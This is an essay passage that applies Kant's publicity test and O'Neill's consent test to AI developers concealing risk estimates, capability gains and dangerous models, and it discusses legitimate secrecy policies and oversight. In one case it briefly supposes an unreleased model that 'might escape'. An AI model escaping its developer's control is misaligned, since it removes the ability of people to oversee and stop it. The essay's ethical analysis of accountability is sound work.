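The first half of the check closely resembles Kant's publicity test, which he sets out near the end of his essay (8:381) as a principle about actions that affect other people's rights. He reasons that if someone cannot admit to a maxim without provoking everyone's resistance, people can only be resisting because the maxim threatens them all with injustice. The test doesn't require an actual announcement, because Kant regards it as an experiment of pure reason.

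In one of Kant's examples, a ruler believes he may break his promises to other states whenever his own state's welfare is at stake. If he said so, nobody would rely on his promises. A developer that privately intended to drop its safety commitments as soon as they became expensive would be in the same position, since the commitments would reassure people only while the intention stayed secret.

Kant says that the publicity principle is "only negative". A maxim that cannot survive publicity is unjust, but one that survives it may be unjust too, because someone with decisive power has no need to hide his maxims (8:385). His own example is rebellion against a tyrant. He thinks the rebels act unjustly, even though deposing the tyrant would do him no wrong, because they could not have announced their maxim when they founded the state. The tyrant, however, can announce that he will execute the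 leaders of any rebellion, since he is strong enough to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that, on this argument, the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims pass.

The main difference between Kant's principle and the check is that the check also requires us to imagine people with the power to refuse. A developer facing a helpless public can publish its 5% estimate and its intention to go ahead without frustrating its plans. This is not wrong under Kant's principle, although that does not establish that the project is just.

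Kant proposed a second, affirmative principle, that maxims which need publicity to achieve their aim agree with both right and politics. "Build the system only if the people at risk vote for it" is such a maxim, since nobody can vote on a plan they have not heard of. But threats need publicity as well. O'Neill's moneylender has to tell the debtor what will happen if he keeps his land, and a tyrant who wants to deter rebels has to let them know about the executions. Kant put off explaining the principle to another occasion, and without more explanation it seems too permissive.

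### Stopping a project for bad reasons

People may stop a good project once they know about it. Before the American Civil War, the Underground Railroad helped enslaved people escape, and it would not have survived if slaveholders had known its routes. Its organisers had to hide their work because other people were acting unjustly. So the fact that openness would end a project proves little by itself.

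The philosopher David Luban suggests a qualification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sound. A plan's collapse under publicity is a sign of injustice only if it collapses for reasons that are at least partly morally justifiable. Suppose legislators would ban an AI system with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster because they had confused it with a robot in a film. Their ban would be weak evidence that the developer had acted unjustly. If the chance were 5%, though, they would be stopping the project because they did not want everyone to be killed, which is a very strong moral justification.

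Luban's qualification could also become an excuse, since a developer may be tempted to treat every objection as a confusion. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, partly because ordinary people would misunderstand or misapply the reasons. He added that this opinion should itself be kept comparatively secret, a position Luban calls "conspiratorial utilitarianism". Directors who followed Sidgwick might hide the 5% for the public's own good and also hide their belief that such things should be hidden. The public could not tell them from directors who were hiding it for money.

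Another difficulty for both Kant's principle and O'Neill's is deciding how much detail to put into the maxim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the police plan a surprise raid on the local mafia. They could not announce "Raid them on Tuesday" without defeating the plan, because the mafia would stay away that day, but they could announce "make surprise raids on criminals". Almost any maxim passes if it is stated generally enough. Suppose a company's safety reports exist mainly to keep investors calm, although readers think their purpose is to inform. The company could not announce the reports' real purpose, but it could probably announce that it communicates in whatever way best serves its legitimate goals.

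A maxim should perhaps include whatever the people exposed to it would need to know to decide whether to object. Most citizens could decide what they think of surprise raids without knowing the date of the next one. They could also decide about a dangerous AI system without knowing how its safeguards work in detail, but they would need to know that the directors accept a 5% chance of killing them. "Develop useful AI responsibly" would therefore be too general, while a maxim that listed the laboratory's passwords would include details they don't need.

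### Secrets a developer may keep

Bok does not think secrecy is bad in itself. Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy*, an essay on her book *Secrets*, quotes her as saying that all deception requires secrecy but that "all secrecy is not meant to deceive". The secret ballot is one harmless kind. Lee's *Bok* reproduces a passage in which Bok says that people need some control over secrecy to protect what they are, intend, do and own. She thinks that without any such control they could not remain sane or free.

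A company has plans and property to protect, so it may reasonably keep quiet about its customers, its prices or a design that cost it a billion dollars. But commercial secrets may also matter to outsiders. The amount of computing power used to train a new model would interest competitors, but it might also be one of the best clues to how capable the model is. Kirkus Reviews notes that Bok offers no single criterion for judging secrets, and that she thinks secret practices guard creativity but "tend to spread and invite abuse".

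Developers can more easily justify withholding security details and dangerous knowledge, because the secrecy protects the people kept from knowing them. If an AI model has found a way to make a virus more contagious, or a flaw in hospital software, almost everybody is safer if the developer does not publish the details. People can agree to this in advance without learning those details.

If Mokrosinska is right about what privacy means, a developer should not describe such secrets as private. Private information is nobody else's business, so other people have little standing to demand oversight of it, though they can legitimately demand oversight of information that is merely secret. She accepts that some groups may have a right to privacy, but denies that governments have one against their citizens, because governments are accountable to them. She argues instead that a democratic state's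 right to rule includes a right to keep some secrets. A company cannot use that argument, because it has no right to rule anyone. Its staff's medical records are private, but a risk it imposes on eight billion people is plainly those people's business.

*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who thought that the case for some secrecy can draw on "the very same democratic values" as the case against it. Voters may want policies that work only if some of the details stay hidden. Thompson's solution is to keep the details secret but make the policy of secrecy public, so that people can debate which kinds of secrets to allow. Bok likewise thought that a democracy could accept only those deceptive practices that people had been able to debate openly beforehand. For example, drivers do not know which cars on a motorway are unmarked police cars,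 but they know that some are, and they could campaign to end the practice.

Under such a policy, a developer would state what kinds of information it withholds, why and for how long. It would also state who outside the company can inspect the material and how someone could challenge a decision to withhold it. California's rule that developers must generally describe what they have redacted from their safety documents covers a small part of this.

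Even refusing to say whether a secret exists can be part of a public policy. American agencies sometimes decline to confirm or deny that they hold a document, which is known as a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a principle permitting this could survive publicity, as long as people can discuss the permitted grounds publicly and there are procedural checks. A developer might have a good reason to give a Glomar response when asked whether its model could defeat a particular bank's security. If it gave the same response when asked whether it had a more dangerous model than the public knew about, people could hardly judge the risk.

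Someone also has to check that the secrets are what the developer says they are. *What We Have Learned about Limiting Knowledge in a Democracy* calls oversight crucial and gives the *Reynolds* case as the unhappy origin of the American state secrets privilege. Widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused on grounds of national security. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became available decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little that looked like a military secret. A judge could have read it in private without endangering anybody. Independent experts could likewise review a developer's withheld security details in private.

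### Five cases

A developer's risk estimate is the simplest thing to hide. Suppose its directors have not published the 5% figure they hold. If board minutes record that publication would end the project, concealment is part of the maxim and the developer fails the first half of the test. If the safety team is still checking its calculations and will publish in June, the delay is incidental, provided the company does not finish the system before then. The verdict would also change if the directors had given the figure to a regulator with the power to stop them, because keeping it from the public would no longer protect the project from refusal. In either case, the developer would still fail the second half if it would ignore the response to the figure's publication in June.

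A secret gain in capability can deprive people of time to object. Suppose outsiders correctly expect that a dangerous system is two years away at the present rate of research. The developer then begins using a new model that triples its researchers' speed, and tells nobody for six months. In that time it does eighteen months' work. The remaining six months' work will take it only two months, while outsiders still think they have eighteen months to object.

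This developer might keep quiet about a faster laboratory for purely commercial reasons, as a phone maker could. But if its directors know that secrecy leaves others less time to refuse, and are counting on that, they fail both halves of the test. Kant describes a large state that wants to absorb a small one lying between its territories. It cannot say so in advance, because the small states would form an alliance against it. A developer that hoped to get too far ahead for anyone to stop it would have the same reason for silence.

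The size of the gain matters a good deal. By one estimate, Anthropic's Model 2 was about a month ahead of its best public model, and Anthropic revealed it within months, so outsiders probably lost little time. A gain that the developer immediately reported to someone who could halt its work would be less troubling still, even if competitors heard nothing for a year.

In the next case, the developer announces that it has a dangerous model and will not release it, so it has not concealed the model. Whether people need a way to refuse depends on where the danger comes from. If the model is dangerous only because criminals might use it, withholding it from customers removes most of the danger, unless someone steals it. If the model might escape, or if the developer is using it to build a more dangerous successor, withholding it leaves people exposed to much the same risk. The developer then fails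 the second half of the test if it would ignore their objections.

The announcement could even mislead them. "We decided not to release it" suggests a maxim of caution, which most people would accept. If the real maxim is to keep the model's advantages for the company's own research, the announcement is the kind of deception O'Neill describes, in which a true statement about a lesser intention hides the main one. The company would do better on the possible-consent test if it said what it was using the model for and if an outside body could order it to stop.

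A developer that withholds security details under a published policy has the best case of the five. Its security measures would fail if everyone knew the details, but only because thieves would exploit them, and on Luban's view that is no sign of injustice. The policy itself can be public and still work. People can also refuse it, if a regulator or court can make the developer change it. The developer would lose this defence if it used the policy to hide an embarrassing failure, as the Air Force used its privilege, or if nobody outside the company could find out whether it had. The defence also covers only the secrecy, since a company may be right to withhold security details about a system that is too dangerous to build.

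The last developer hides nothing. It has published its estimate, the evidence for it, and its intention to go ahead, and the people at risk have no institution through which they could refuse. It passes Kant's publicity principle because it is strong enough not to need secrets, a possibility that worried Kant himself. It fails O'Neill's test if it would override a refusal.

Such a developer might reply that the missing institution is not its fault and so cannot be part of its maxim. That would be a fair reply from a developer that would in fact stop if people collectively said no. Most developers could easily claim this, but the claim would be more credible from one that gave an independent body, answerable to the people at risk, binding power to halt its training runs. It would be much less credible from one that had campaigned against every law that might give the public such a power, because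 that developer would have helped to make refusal impossible. The verdict would also be different if the risk were no greater than that of ordinary traffic, or if the developer kept within a limit that a legislature had debated and set.
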